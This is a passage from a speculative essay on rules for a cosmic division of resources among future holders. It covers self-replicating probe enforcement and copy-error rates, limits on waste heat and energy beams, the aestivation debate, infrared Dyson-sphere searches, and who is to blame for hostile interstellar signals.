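Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that an asteroid mined by a probe would be difficult to tell from a natural one. Nuclear reactors on the Moon would leave unusual isotope ratios, but someone would have to go there to find them.

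*Copying* is the clearest evidence, but it comes too late. Suppose the nearest enforcer is 1,000 light-years away and can send help at half the speed of light. It learns of the first copy after 1,000 years, and help takes another 2,000 years to arrive. The older design takes 500 years to copy itself, which leaves time for six doublings, or 64 probes. If copying took 30 years, there would be time for 100 doublings, and the replicators alone would weigh 20 times as much as Jupiter, although they would have run out of planets long before reaching that mass.

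| Encroachment begins at | Innocent acts the rule would stop | Encroachment it would miss or catch too late |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Nearly all settlement | Very little |
| Launch, judged by direction | Trips to the holder's own stars along the same line | Small, slow probes and detours |
| Transit | The same trips | Nearly everything, since nobody can see the probe |
| Arrival | Few, mainly emergency stops | Quiet arrivals far from any enforcer |
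| Mining | Very few | Careful mining, and probes that wait |
| Copying | Almost none | The first copy, and all those that follow before help comes |

A missed replicator is usually much worse than a delayed launch. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, guesses that self-replicating machines would have a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if someone released them. Even with a million-year delay, a holder loses very few of its galaxies. So it makes sense to use launch as the trigger for the enforcer at the source, with a better criterion than direction, and arrival as the trigger for the enforcer at the destination.

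### Passing through, watching, mining and drifting in

"Arrival" should mean stopping. If each region of space belongs to whoever holds the nearest star, holders can hardly reach their own stars without crossing somebody else's space, so a ban on passing through would keep them at home. A limit test suits these transits. The division could allow a fixed number per century, as long as each probe keeps a minimum distance from any planet or machinery and doesn't brake. The distance matters because a 5-kilogram probe that hit a planet at 99% of the speed of light would release as much energy as 650 megatons of TNT, 13 times the yield of the largest nuclear test in history.

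A probe that stops only to observe takes nothing and may disturb nothing, so it would pass a harm test. But Ellery lists military intelligence among the reasons for sending such probes, and an enforcer can't tell a probe that only observes from one that will copy itself later. The crossing test avoids both problems because it counts any stop without consent as encroachment. It shouldn't apply to telescopes at home, which collect only light that has already left the share.

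The crossing test also fits a probe that takes material. The probe in Andromeda encroached when it stopped, and its malfunction is no defence. Payment doesn't help either. Ellery imagines that an alien probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in return for the minerals it used, and considers a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything including itself, the obvious choice. A holder that wanted its share left alone would probably mind the gift more than the mining. (If nobody owns the asteroid, taking it isn't encroachment unless the division says so, even if holders race for it.)

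Debris and dead probes should be judged by a limit test, as natural dust is. Both may be common. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) questions whether any materials could survive 10,000 years or more in transit, and at 99% of the speed of light the trip to Andromeda takes about 360,000 years by the probe's own clock. The limit should be in joules as well as kilograms, because a one-gram fragment at that speed carries as much energy as 130,000 tonnes of TNT.

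The drafters can limit the *probability* that debris arrives still able to copy itself. A weight limit would not work, because an *E. coli* bacterium weighs only half a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself. A complete ban would be unrealistic, because nobody can prove that a wrecked probe contains nothing that still works.

### One chance in 10,000

Planetary protection, the effort to keep Earth's microbes off other worlds, already works partly this way. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the main policy, which it describes as voluntary and not legally binding (COSPAR, 2024). NASA also has its own requirements. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) describes the limit on the probability that the spacecraft would contaminate an ocean or other body of liquid water. For Jupiter's moon Europa,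 the limit is one chance in 10,000 per mission.

COSPAR has also had to define where contamination could spread. Some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40°C, but nothing can live in them because too little of the water is available to organisms. According to COSPAR (2025), the policy for icy worlds therefore uses temperature as its index rather than the presence of liquid water. The drafters of a division could likewise use the available sunlight and metal, which an enforcer can measure, to define where a replicator might copy itself.

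A limit on each mission's risk doesn't cap the total risk. Ten thousand missions that each just met the limit would together have a 63% chance of contaminating Europa at least once. In the 1960s, COSPAR capped the total risk to Mars at one in 1,000 for the whole period of exploration and divided it among the spacefaring countries. It abandoned that approach in the 1980s, partly because scientists couldn't agree on how likely a microbe was to grow on Mars. A total cap matters much more for replicators, because a single launch can lead to a trillion more.

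### Forty doublings

Suppose each probe builds two successors and then stops working. After 40 doublings, the latest generation has about 1.1 trillion probes, and the whole lineage has built about 2.2 trillion. If one copy in 10¹² is defective, the lineage will build about two defective probes. If the rate is one in 10¹⁵, the chance of any defect is roughly one in 450.

An inspector who examined a single probe would call either design practically perfect. The tolerance must therefore apply to the lineage. If the holders accept a total risk of *ε* and the lineage can build *N* probes, the defect rate per copy must be no more than about

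*p* = *ε* / *N*

For a total risk of one in a million and 2.2 trillion probes, *p* is about 5 in 10¹⁹.

This counts only new defects, but probes may also pass defects on. Early defects are rarer than late ones but have more descendants. These two effects cancel, so the defects that arise in each generation add the same expected number of defective probes to the final generation. At one defect in 10¹² copies, the final generation would have about 44 defective probes on average. Usually it would have only a few, but very rarely a defect in one of the first two copies would affect about 550 billion probes in that generation.

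An inherited defect has less chance to spread if probes copy themselves for fewer generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first probe to arrive builds a Dyson swarm and launches probes to nearly every other star at once, instead of the probes hopping from star to star. This fills a galaxy in two or three generations, so a limit of three would hardly hinder honest settlers.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a physical counter to enforce such a limit. Each machine has a tail of blank memory cells and removes one before it makes a copy, much as telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, shorten when a cell divides. With two offspring per generation and parents that keep working, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines. But a machine that makes more than one offspring per generation needs a second counter, and Ellery warns that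 if the second counter fails, copying can run out of control like cancer. *N* then depends on a part that may be defective.

A probe could also run out of something it can't make. The metallurgist at Centauri Dreams doubts that probes could do without "vitamins", components brought from home. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, would use such a dependence to control lunar replicators, which would need sodium and chlorine from Earth. Nobody could cut off supplies to a probe in another galaxy, but its builder could limit it to three generations by packing only enough vitamins for that many. The limit would hold until a copy found a substitute.

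### Can the copies stay accurate?

The debate about copying errors grew out of the puzzle of why no alien probes have turned up here. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) recounts the early exchange. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that no wise civilisation would build replicators, because a mutation might lead them to consume the whole galaxy. Frank Tipler had already replied that engineers could ensure that mutant copies never started working, perhaps with a simple checksum, a number computed from the blueprint that stops matching if the blueprint changes.

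Wiley sides with Tipler. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Even with engineering no better than biology, the galaxy's risk of a runaway would be about 100,000 times smaller than a person's risk of cancer. But about 40% of people get cancer, which puts the risk at around four in a million per galaxy. At that rate, about 16,000 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies would have a runaway. It is also unclear why building a spacecraft should go wrong only as often as dividing a cell.

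Better engineering could lower the risk a lot. Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in 10⁹, and they consider one in 10¹⁵ desirable. These rates are per bit, so even at one in 10¹⁵, a blueprint of a trillion bits would have a wrong bit in one copy out of 1,000. Limiting faulty copies to one in 10¹⁵ would require an error rate of one bit in 10²⁷. That may be feasible, because engineers can nest one error-correcting code inside another, and the error rate falls exponentially while the resources needed rise only linearly. Most wrong bits would presumably do no harm.

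An error-correcting code for the blueprint cannot prevent wear in the machinery. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that slightly inaccurate tools build even less accurate tools, even when the software is unchanged. In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and copying stops when performance falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations (0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1). If each generation travels five light-years, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. Kowald expects builders to accept this limit, because higher accuracy would slow copying and they would have little interest in results thousands of years away.

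An enforcer shouldn't count on probes wearing out. In Kowald's model, probes would still work 86% as well as the original after the three generations that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires. The parts that steer a probe or keep it out of other holders' shares might also fail long before it stops copying itself.

Tests should therefore cover the whole machine, operating without outside help, because a probe that makes flawless copies in its builder's workshop may do much worse on an asteroid. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that a robust replicator must correct its own errors rather than rely on its surroundings to correct them.

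### When mutants eat the originals

Some mutants might prey on other probes. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) notes that cannibalising another probe is probably the most energy-efficient way to build a new one, so a mutant would find a neighbour's machines more attractive than a worthless asteroid. Forgan simulated original probes and predators travelling among 500 stars. The predators lived only on other probes, so their numbers fell when prey became scarce. Both populations either levelled off or kept rising and falling, and many originals survived.

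Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant could presumably still mine asteroids. With *x* originals and *y* mutants, their model is

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Originals copy themselves at rate *α*, are eaten by mutants at rate *β* and turn into mutants at a small rate *B*. Mutants multiply by eating originals (at rate *δ*) and by mining (at rate *A*), and they wear out at rate *γ*. If *A* is greater than *γ*, mutants multiply even without originals to eat. Once there are more than (*α* − *B*)/*β* mutants, the originals disappear faster than they copy themselves, and eventually only mutants remain.

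The rates in both models are made up, so neither can predict what real probes would do. But the second model shows why an enforcer shouldn't identify a lineage by its resemblance to the original design. If mutants took over, the enforcer would lose track of the lineage when it most needed to follow it.

Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering material when it no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. Linking recognition to gathering raises the chance that one mutation affects both, which might produce predators that eat only the originals and keep the total population down. A smaller population is a drawback for explorers who want as many probes as possible. An enforcer would welcome it, but should still want the kill code to be independent of the machinery it is meant to stop.

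### Who answers for the copies

Resemblance can also mislead an enforcer about who made a copy. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) studies grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and concludes that a record of events can't by itself show whether a pattern built its own copy or the grid copied it, because the two cases differ only in what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose a factory in Andromeda duplicates any machine that lands nearby, and a probe lands there. The copies are identical to the probe, but the factory made them. To establish descent, the enforcer has to determine whether the probe would have produced them without the factory.

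Courts have faced a similar question about crops. In *Monsanto Canada v. Schmeiser* (2004), a Saskatchewan farmer found herbicide-resistant canola on his land, saved its seed and planted about 1,000 acres with it the next year. The Supreme Court of Canada held 5–4 that he had infringed Monsanto's patent, regardless of how the first plants got there. In a 2013 soybean case, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that seeds copy themselves, which it called the "blame-the-bean defense", because the farmer had controlled their reproduction.

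These cases suggest that whoever deliberately multiplies a replicator should answer for the new copies. Unless someone else intervenes, that is the holder who launched it. The launcher should also answer for mutants, because mutation is foreseeable and excusing it would reward careless copying. If another holder captures, alters and releases a probe, that holder should answer for what the alteration causes. The same rules should cover private launches. COSPAR explains that the current planetary protection policy cites the Outer Space Treaty article that makes countries responsible for private activities in space as well as their own.

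It may be impossible to prove who altered a probe. Each probe could carry a signed record of changes, and the launcher could be held responsible if the record is missing, but a rival could erase the record to frame the launcher. The enforcer can still stop the probe before determining who altered it, because the answer affects only who is liable.

In 2006, the US rice industry found traces of an unapproved genetically modified variety, and government investigators couldn't determine how it had escaped. Its developer, Bayer, lost several trials and agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million, without the farmers having to trace every grain back to a test plot.

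Australian courts decided *Marsh v. Baxter* the other way. In 2010, wind carried cut genetically modified canola onto Steve Marsh's organic farm, and about 70% of the farm lost its organic certification. Marsh sued the neighbour who had grown the canola, but lost in 2014 and again on appeal. The courts considered the plants physically harmless and attributed the loss of certification to how the certifier applied its own standards. They were essentially applying a harm test, which gave little weight to what Marsh wanted to use the land for. A crossing test would have protected him, and it is safer for probes because it is much harder to tell whether a replicator is harmless than whether canola is.

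### No launch without a companion

At the source, the enforcer still needs a better criterion for encroachment than a probe's direction. Under Forethought's rule that every probe must carry a copy of the enforcer, encroachment means launching a probe without one. The enforcer then only has to check that a working copy is on board, rather than guess whether the probe is bound for Andromeda or for one of the 250,000 galaxies behind it. An enforcer at the destination can make the same check, so the two should agree without communicating. If a probe carrying a copy goes off course, the copy can stop it from mining the nearest asteroid.

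A companion as heavy as a 30-gram replicator would double the fuel and launch energy, which is still trivial for a holder with a Dyson swarm. Surveillance is a bigger burden. Forethought thinks the enforcer might need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system, but that may not be enough, because a small workshop could launch a slow 30-gram replicator or hide one on a comet that was already leaving the system. To catch these, the enforcer would have to inspect nearly everything that left. The rule also misses probes that departed before it was adopted and blueprints sent by radio to an existing factory.

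The companions are also copies, so they can be defective too. Suppose probes and companions each acquire a defect once in 10¹² copies, later copies inherit it, and defects in the two are independent. After 40 doublings, the last generation has an expected 44 defective probes, but the expected number of pairs in which both are defective is only about two billionths. If the same worn tools build both, however, one fault can make both defective, and most of this protection disappears. Each companion should therefore have its own blueprint and tools, even though sharing the probe's would save weight on every launch.

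## Waste heat, light and energy beams

Even if a holder keeps its probes at home, its heat will leave its territory. As Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a Dyson swarm must in the long run give off as heat all the power it collects, except what it sends away in an orderly form, such as a radio beam.

Storing the energy only postpones this. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) puts chemical storage at about one electronvolt per atom, so a battery with as many atoms as Jupiter would be full after storing the Sun's whole output for about 15 years. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) calculates that the same output could pull Jupiter apart, atom by atom, in less than 1,000 years. A holder might turn some of the energy into antimatter, or use *reversible* computers, which in principle give off no heat as long as they never erase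 anything. But even reversible computers make errors, and correcting errors means erasing bits. A ban on giving off heat would therefore rule out nearly all activity and, strictly speaking, stars as well.

Enclosing a star doesn't add to its heat. If a swarm of radius *R* absorbs all of a star's power *L* and radiates it outwards at temperature *T*, then

*L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴

where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. For the Sun and a swarm at Earth's distance, *T* is about 394 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero). A swarm 100 times wider would be at only 39 K, but it would have 10,000 times the area, and the total power would again be *L*. Only the wavelength changes. Sunlight is brightest at about 0.5 micrometres, and the two swarms would be brightest at about 7 and 74. If the Milky Way shines like 40 billion Suns, either kind of light delivers about 2 × 10⁻⁹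 W/m² in Andromeda.

### What a neighbour's star does to a cold computer

The cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, has a temperature of 2.73 K and delivers σ*T*⁴, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ W/m², to every surface. If a neighbour runs a Sun-like source 4.2 light-years away, about the distance from the Sun to the nearest star, its power *L* spreads over a sphere of radius *d*. The flux on arrival is *L*/4π*d*², or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ W/m², which is less than 1% of the background.

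A black ball floating there catches the neighbour's light over its cross-section but radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. If *F* is the neighbour's flux and *T*₀ the temperature of the background, the ball settles at a temperature *T* where

*T*⁴ = *T*₀⁴ + *F*/4σ

This comes to about 0.001 K above the background.

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the computer's temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 2.73 K, the minimum is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, and the neighbour raises it by 0.04%. A refrigerator can keep the computer colder than its surroundings, but the work of pumping the heat out brings the total energy used back to at least the minimum for erasing at the outside temperature.

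Now let the background cool a thousandfold, which should take roughly 120 billion years.

| | Today | Background 1,000 times colder |
|---|---|---|
| Background temperature | 2.73 K | 0.0027 K |
| Flux from the background | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ W/m² | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ W/m² |
| Flux from the neighbour | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² |
| Temperature of the ball | 0.001 K above the background | 0.54 K |
| Minimum cost per bit without the neighbour | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶ J |
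| Minimum cost per bit with the neighbour | 0.04% more | 200 times more |

Although the neighbour has changed nothing, its heat now reduces the computing that the holder of the ball can do with the same energy by 99.5%. Shielding only partly helps, because temperature depends on the fourth root of the flux. A shield that blocked 99.9% of the neighbour's heat would still leave the ball at about 0.1 K, or 35 times the background temperature.

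These calculations assume a perfectly black ball that produces no heat and has no other light falling on it. The last assumption is false today. Garrett puts the energy of starlight in the Sun's part of the galaxy at two to four times that of the background, enough to keep a dark object at 3.5 to 4 K. One more Sun-like source would warm it by less than 0.0005 K. If the other stars were still shining in 120 billion years, the ball would stay above 3 K and the neighbour would hardly affect its temperature. Surrounding those stars with swarms wouldn't cool the ball, because the swarms would give off just as much power.

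The right-hand column therefore describes a place where one neighbour still burns fuel after almost everyone else has stopped. No star like the Sun lasts that long, so the neighbour would have to be running on fuel it had saved. The holder of the ball would also have to use very little power, because machines giving off more than about 5 billionths of a watt per square metre of the ball's surface would warm the ball more than the neighbour did.

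### Does it pay to wait for the cold?

Whether a holder can complain about the factor of 200 depends on whether it has a good reason to save its computing for a colder universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it does. They suggest that we see no aliens because the aliens are *aestivating*, or sleeping through a hot season as some animals do. A joule can do more computing as the universe cools, until accelerating expansion stops the cooling at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years. By then, a joule could do 10³⁰ times as much computing as it can now, and the mass-energy of the Earth could do more than that of the entire observable universe could today.

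A holder with this plan would be extremely sensitive to heat. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin on about 10 billion watts, roughly the output of a large power station. By their formula, if it also had to shed the heat of one Sun-like star, its temperature would rise more than 10,000-fold. They expect aestivators to leave machines on guard to stop anyone from reducing the value of their domain. Such a holder would presumably want the enforcer to shut down all its neighbours.

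Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the aestivators misapply Landauer's formula. The formula gives the energy needed to dump disorder into surroundings at temperature *T*, but a civilisation doesn't have to dump it into the cosmic background. If it owns two tanks of gas, one hot and one cold, an engine running between them can power the machine that erases the bits, and the disorder goes into the colder tank. This works until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on the tanks' initial temperature difference, not on the temperature of the background.

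On this view, the scarce resource is negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error whenever it is used. The universe is still full of hot things next to cold things, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. That changes only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it can even wall off some of the background radiation and use that as another reservoir.

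In practice, waiting also loses energy. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, points out that nobody could plausibly recover later a lot of the energy that is available now. Sandberg and colleagues had already answered part of this by noting that stars radiate away little of their mass, so the loss is small for anyone who can turn the rest into energy.

The reply seems right about the universe as it is now. It is less decisive about the far future, because both sides treat the background as an infinite heat bath, and Bennett and colleagues admit that a more realistic model might undo both arguments. A holder who is merely waiting therefore has a weak claim, since it could erase the same bits today with its own hot and cold matter. The claim becomes serious only once the holder has used up its own temperature differences and needs the cold background.

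Even then, the unwanted heat is also a power supply. Light from a swarm at 394 K is valuable to a machine at half a kelvin. In the cold universe of the table, each square metre that faced the neighbour would collect enough of it to erase nearly 4 quadrillion bits a second. (A holder who wanted darkness for its own sake would get nothing out of this.)

### A limit that ages badly

A fixed limit on heat can be harmless when the parties sign it and ruinous later, even if no one breaks it. Suppose the founders cap the heat arriving from a neighbour at 10⁻⁷ W/m², enough to allow five Sun-like sources 4.2 light-years away. Today, a neighbour at the cap would warm a black ball by 0.005 K, and probably no one would object. Once the cosmic background has cooled a thousandfold, a neighbour at the same cap could raise the energy needed for computing 300 times.

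The limit could be tied to the background, much as radio engineers tie interference limits to a receiver's own noise, but it would eventually become the ban on activity that the founders were trying to avoid. If neighbours could warm the ball by no more than 1%, the limit would today allow 26 Sun-like sources at 4.2 light-years. But the permitted flux is proportional to the fourth power of the background temperature, so after the cooling it would be a trillionth of what it is now. A single Sun-like source would then have to be more than 800,000 light-years away, several times the width of the Milky Way.

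So a fixed limit favours holders who keep burning fuel, and a limit tied to the background favours those who wait. The founders could write a schedule between the two, but it would be simpler to keep the two kinds of holder apart. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the expansion of the universe will isolate a typical cluster of galaxies in about 120 billion years, around the time the background has cooled a thousandfold. A holder who means to wait should therefore bargain for a whole group or cluster of galaxies, even a small one, rather than for more stars with neighbours among them.

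### Beams, aimed heat, shade and gravity

Heat that spreads in all directions gets weak quickly, but a beam doesn't. If a laser transmitter has power *P*, area *A* and wavelength λ, the flux at the centre of its beam at a large distance *d* is at most

*PA*/(λ²*d*²)

Suppose a holder diverts a millionth of its star's output into a transmitter 100 kilometres across that emits at a wavelength of one micrometre. At 4.2 light-years, the beam would be roughly 1,000 kilometres wide and deliver about 1.9 billion W/m², or 1.4 million times as much as sunlight delivers to the Earth. Anyone outside the beam would see the swarm's heat drop by one part in a million, if they could measure it that well.

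*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, mentions speculation about Dyson spheres as directed-energy weapons. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a peaceful use, in which Dyson swarms shine light onto a collapsing gas cloud so that it breaks up into small stars, keeping its matter out of black holes. They estimate that this would take about 4 × 10³⁶ joules, which the Sun emits in about 350 years. Doing this to somebody else's cloud would be encroachment, even with good intentions.

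No warning can reach the target before the beam does, so the enforcer at the source has to act instead of the one at the target. It can do so in time because it can measure the transmitter's power, size and wavelength and look up the distance to whatever lies in the beam's path.

A holder could also aim ordinary heat. Mirrors on one side of a swarm would double the flux on the other side. This is much less dangerous than a laser, because mirrors and lenses can't heat a target above the temperature of the source, so a swarm at 394 K could heat it to 394 K at most. The enforcer can compare the flux towards the neighbour with the average over all directions, without having to determine whether the holder aimed the heat on purpose.

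*Shading* is the reverse complaint, that a neighbour has taken light away. The crossing test covers panels placed between a holder's star and the holder's planets, because they are inside the holder's share. The case is harder when a neighbour encloses its own star. Across several light-years the lost light is worth almost nothing, and a right to it would stop every owner from using its own star. But many stars come in pairs. Suppose two Sun-like stars with different holders are 20 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. Each gives the other's planets about 3.4 W/m² of light. If one holder builds a swarm around its star, the other's planets receive the same power as infrared, so the power meter shows no change. A machine with radiators at 300 K could turn at most 95% of the starlight into work, but only 24% of the infrared.

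Gravity also crosses borders, and nobody can shield against it. Building things hardly affects it, because a dismantled star pulls on distant neighbours just as it did before, as long as the material stays nearby. The danger comes from moving stars, because the pull that disturbs a neighbour's planets falls with the cube of the distance. A star like the Sun, 4.2 light-years away, disturbs the Earth's orbit with about one ten-million-billionth of the Sun's own pull. At 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, it would disturb the orbit with two billionths of the Sun's pull, about 20 million times as much.

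A giant mirror pushes a star only weakly, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that the push would be enough to arrange close encounters between stars within a few million years. Each encounter can change a star's speed far more than the mirror did. The natural rule is to require a minimum distance from other holders' planets and machinery, which the enforcer applies to the star's predicted path when the steering begins. The rule wouldn't apply to a star that is drifting without being steered.

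### Three limits and five cases

The founders could limit heat and light in at least three ways. A limit on *total flux* caps the average power per square metre that reaches a neighbour's border from everything a holder owns, including its stars. A limit on *excess flux* counts only the flux beyond what those stars would naturally produce. A limit on *direction* caps the strongest flux that a holder sends to any point in another share, even for an hour. This last cap might be a thousandth of a watt per square metre, far more than lasers used for ordinary messages would deliver.

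| Case | Total flux | Excess flux | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star swells into a red giant and becomes 2,000 times as bright | May be a violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| A holder encloses a star with a swarm | Allowed if the bare star was | Allowed | Allowed |
| A holder burns the fuel of 100 stars at once | May be a violation | Violation | Allowed |
| A holder fires the laser described above | Allowed, since the average barely changes | Allowed | Violation |
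| A holder encloses one star of a close pair | Allowed if the bare star was | Allowed | Depends on the cap, as it did for the bare star |

The limit on total flux works worst, because a holder can breach it merely because a star ages. Excess flux is a better measure for diffuse heat, and limiting it never stops holders from using the starlight they already have. A separate limit on direction covers beams. None of the three limits works properly for the close pair, because the quality of the light changed there. Giving both stars to one holder would be easier than writing a clause for this case.

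The enforcer should calculate a star's natural output from its mass, age and composition at the time of the agreement. Later measurements would be unreliable because, as Wright explains, a swarm that sends enough heat back to its star could make the star expand, cool and dim. The limit on excess flux also penalizes holders who save fuel. If a holder takes a star apart and burns the hydrogen after the star would have died, everything the holder emits counts as excess. The founders could let holders carry unused output forward, but it would need an expiry date. Otherwise, a holder could save its emissions for the cold era, when heat does the most harm.

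### What infrared telescopes have found

Astronomers have been searching for alien waste heat since the 1980s, and an enforcer watching from a distance would face many of the same difficulties. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examined about five million stars and in 2024 named seven candidates for partial Dyson spheres. All were red dwarfs within about 1,000 light-years that seemed to give off too much infrared. In the best-fitting models, swarms at 100 to 275 K caught 7% to 17% of the star's light.

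In 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that the extra infrared comes from distant galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars, offset by about one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree). The WISE satellite, which had measured the excess, couldn't separate the galaxies from the stars because it blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds.

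The other five probably have a similar explanation. For most of the seven, the apparent position of the source shifts between visible light and infrared, as it would if a second object produced the infrared. Several also have radio emission nearby, which is rare for red dwarfs. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dust-covered galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied the original seven and three more, and found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. They still have no clear explanation for the infrared from the candidates that the Webb telescope hasn't examined.

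Searches of whole galaxies have found nothing either. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies and asked whether adding swarms improved the fit. It didn't for any of them. To see what they could have missed, they added artificial swarms to the data, and in quiet galaxies they could detect ones that used 4% to 5% of the starlight. In a galaxy like the Milky Way, that would be the output of well over a billion Suns. (For quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit was stricter, under 0.3%.)

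*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers far more galaxies, about 20,000, and puts an upper limit on warm waste heat of 2% to 3% of starlight. But as Curtis and colleagues point out, the method counts all the infrared as possibly artificial, so it can't identify a swarm, only set a limit. It also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole, where waste heat would be hardest to recognise.

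Radiating waste heat at a lower temperature doesn't hide it. Garrett calculates that radiating one watt takes 425 square metres of radiator at 12 K, compared with about a thousandth of a square metre at 300 K, so a cold swarm has to be enormous. Existing surveys of nearby stars could in principle reveal about 10²⁰ watts of such heat, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Someone who wanted to hide might do better by imitating nature. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on computing around black holes, suggests that builders could disguise their signals as astrophysical phenomena.

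An enforcer would have better telescopes, but it would also need to know whose heat it was detecting. From Andromeda, a telescope with WISE's resolution would merge everything in a patch of the Milky Way at least 70 light-years wide, which could contain thousands of stars with many different holders. Even a sharp view of a single swarm would not reveal all of its properties. Wright counts eleven unknown properties of a star and its sphere, but at most six quantities that a distant observer could measure.

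An enforcer should therefore measure heat at the source, where it can surround a star with instruments and background galaxies don't interfere. It would also need to monitor the star's rotation. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes drawing energy from a star's rotation, which would give off about a hundred million times less heat than a full Dyson sphere. A thief could take half of a star's spin over a billion years without showing up in any infrared survey. An enforcer beside the star could notice it slowing down if the dated list of stars also recorded how fast each one was spinning.

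## Hostile signals and threats

Limits on heat and light would not stop the radio signal in the opening example, which carries a computer program and instructions for running it to Andromeda. Suppose a holder in the Milky Way uses the 100-kilometre laser transmitter described above to send one gigabyte to a receiver of the same width. If the aim is perfect, nothing blocks the beam and one photon arrives for each bit, the transmission takes about 14,000 joules, or a quarter of the energy in a phone battery. If the sender widens the beam to a light-year to allow for poor aim, the transmission takes the output of a large power station for about six hours. Either way, less than two billionths of a joule reaches the receiver.

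A signal this weak has no effect on a rock, but if a computer runs the program, its holder could lose the whole galaxy. It is hard to say who caused the harm, because it required both the sender to send the message and the receiver to act on it. It helps to ask whether the receiver would have responded the same way if it had known everything the sender knew about the message. If so, the receiver chose the result; otherwise, the sender caused it by hiding something or bypassing the receiver's judgment.

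| Signal | What the receiver does | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Leaves its receiver on | The sender |
| Code that exploits a flaw in the receiver | Processes the signal as usual | The sender |
| A design that is dangerous when built | Builds it | The sender if it hid the danger, otherwise mainly the receiver |
| Manipulative persuasion | Believes it and acts on it | Both |
| Ordinary argument | Thinks about it and changes its mind | The receiver, if it is harm at all |
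| A threat | Pays or refuses | The sender |

Jamming, which means drowning a channel in noise, is the easy case because a power meter can detect it. A rule can limit the interference relative to the receiver's own noise, as radio law does. The limit should be stricter for channels that carry warnings about probes or corrections to enforcers. In most other cases, the enforcer would have to know what the sender knew and predict what the receiver would have done with that knowledge.

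### Code from a stranger

In 2006, the physicist Richard Carrigan warned that a signal detected in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) might contain harmful code (summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal*, 2006). He mainly argued that sending a lot of information at the speed of light is cheap even with present technology, and that a message can easily be too large for its purpose to be apparent. By his estimates, an education through graduate school fits into 1 to 10 gigabytes, and the useful content of the human genome into 0.05 gigabytes. He suggested that astronomers decontaminate signals by studying them on isolated computers.

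*The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan, 2017), first presented in 2002, mentions the obvious objection that aliens could hardly write a virus for machines they had never seen, because computer code is so idiosyncratic. In a reply on the SETI League's website, Leech concluded that Carrigan's fears were unfounded. The astronomer Andrew Siemion told Gizmodo that a signal might be able to overflow a memory buffer and run its own code, but only if the sender knew the receiving software very well.

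The holders of a division might well have that knowledge, because they come from the same civilisation and would probably start out with similar computers. The farther away the target is, the more out of date the knowledge will be when an attack arrives. A neighbour 4.2 light-years away sees its target as it was 4.2 years ago, and the attack takes another 4.2 years to arrive, so the attacker has to guess how the target's computers will have changed over 8.4 years. An attacker in the Milky Way targeting Andromeda has to guess five million years ahead.

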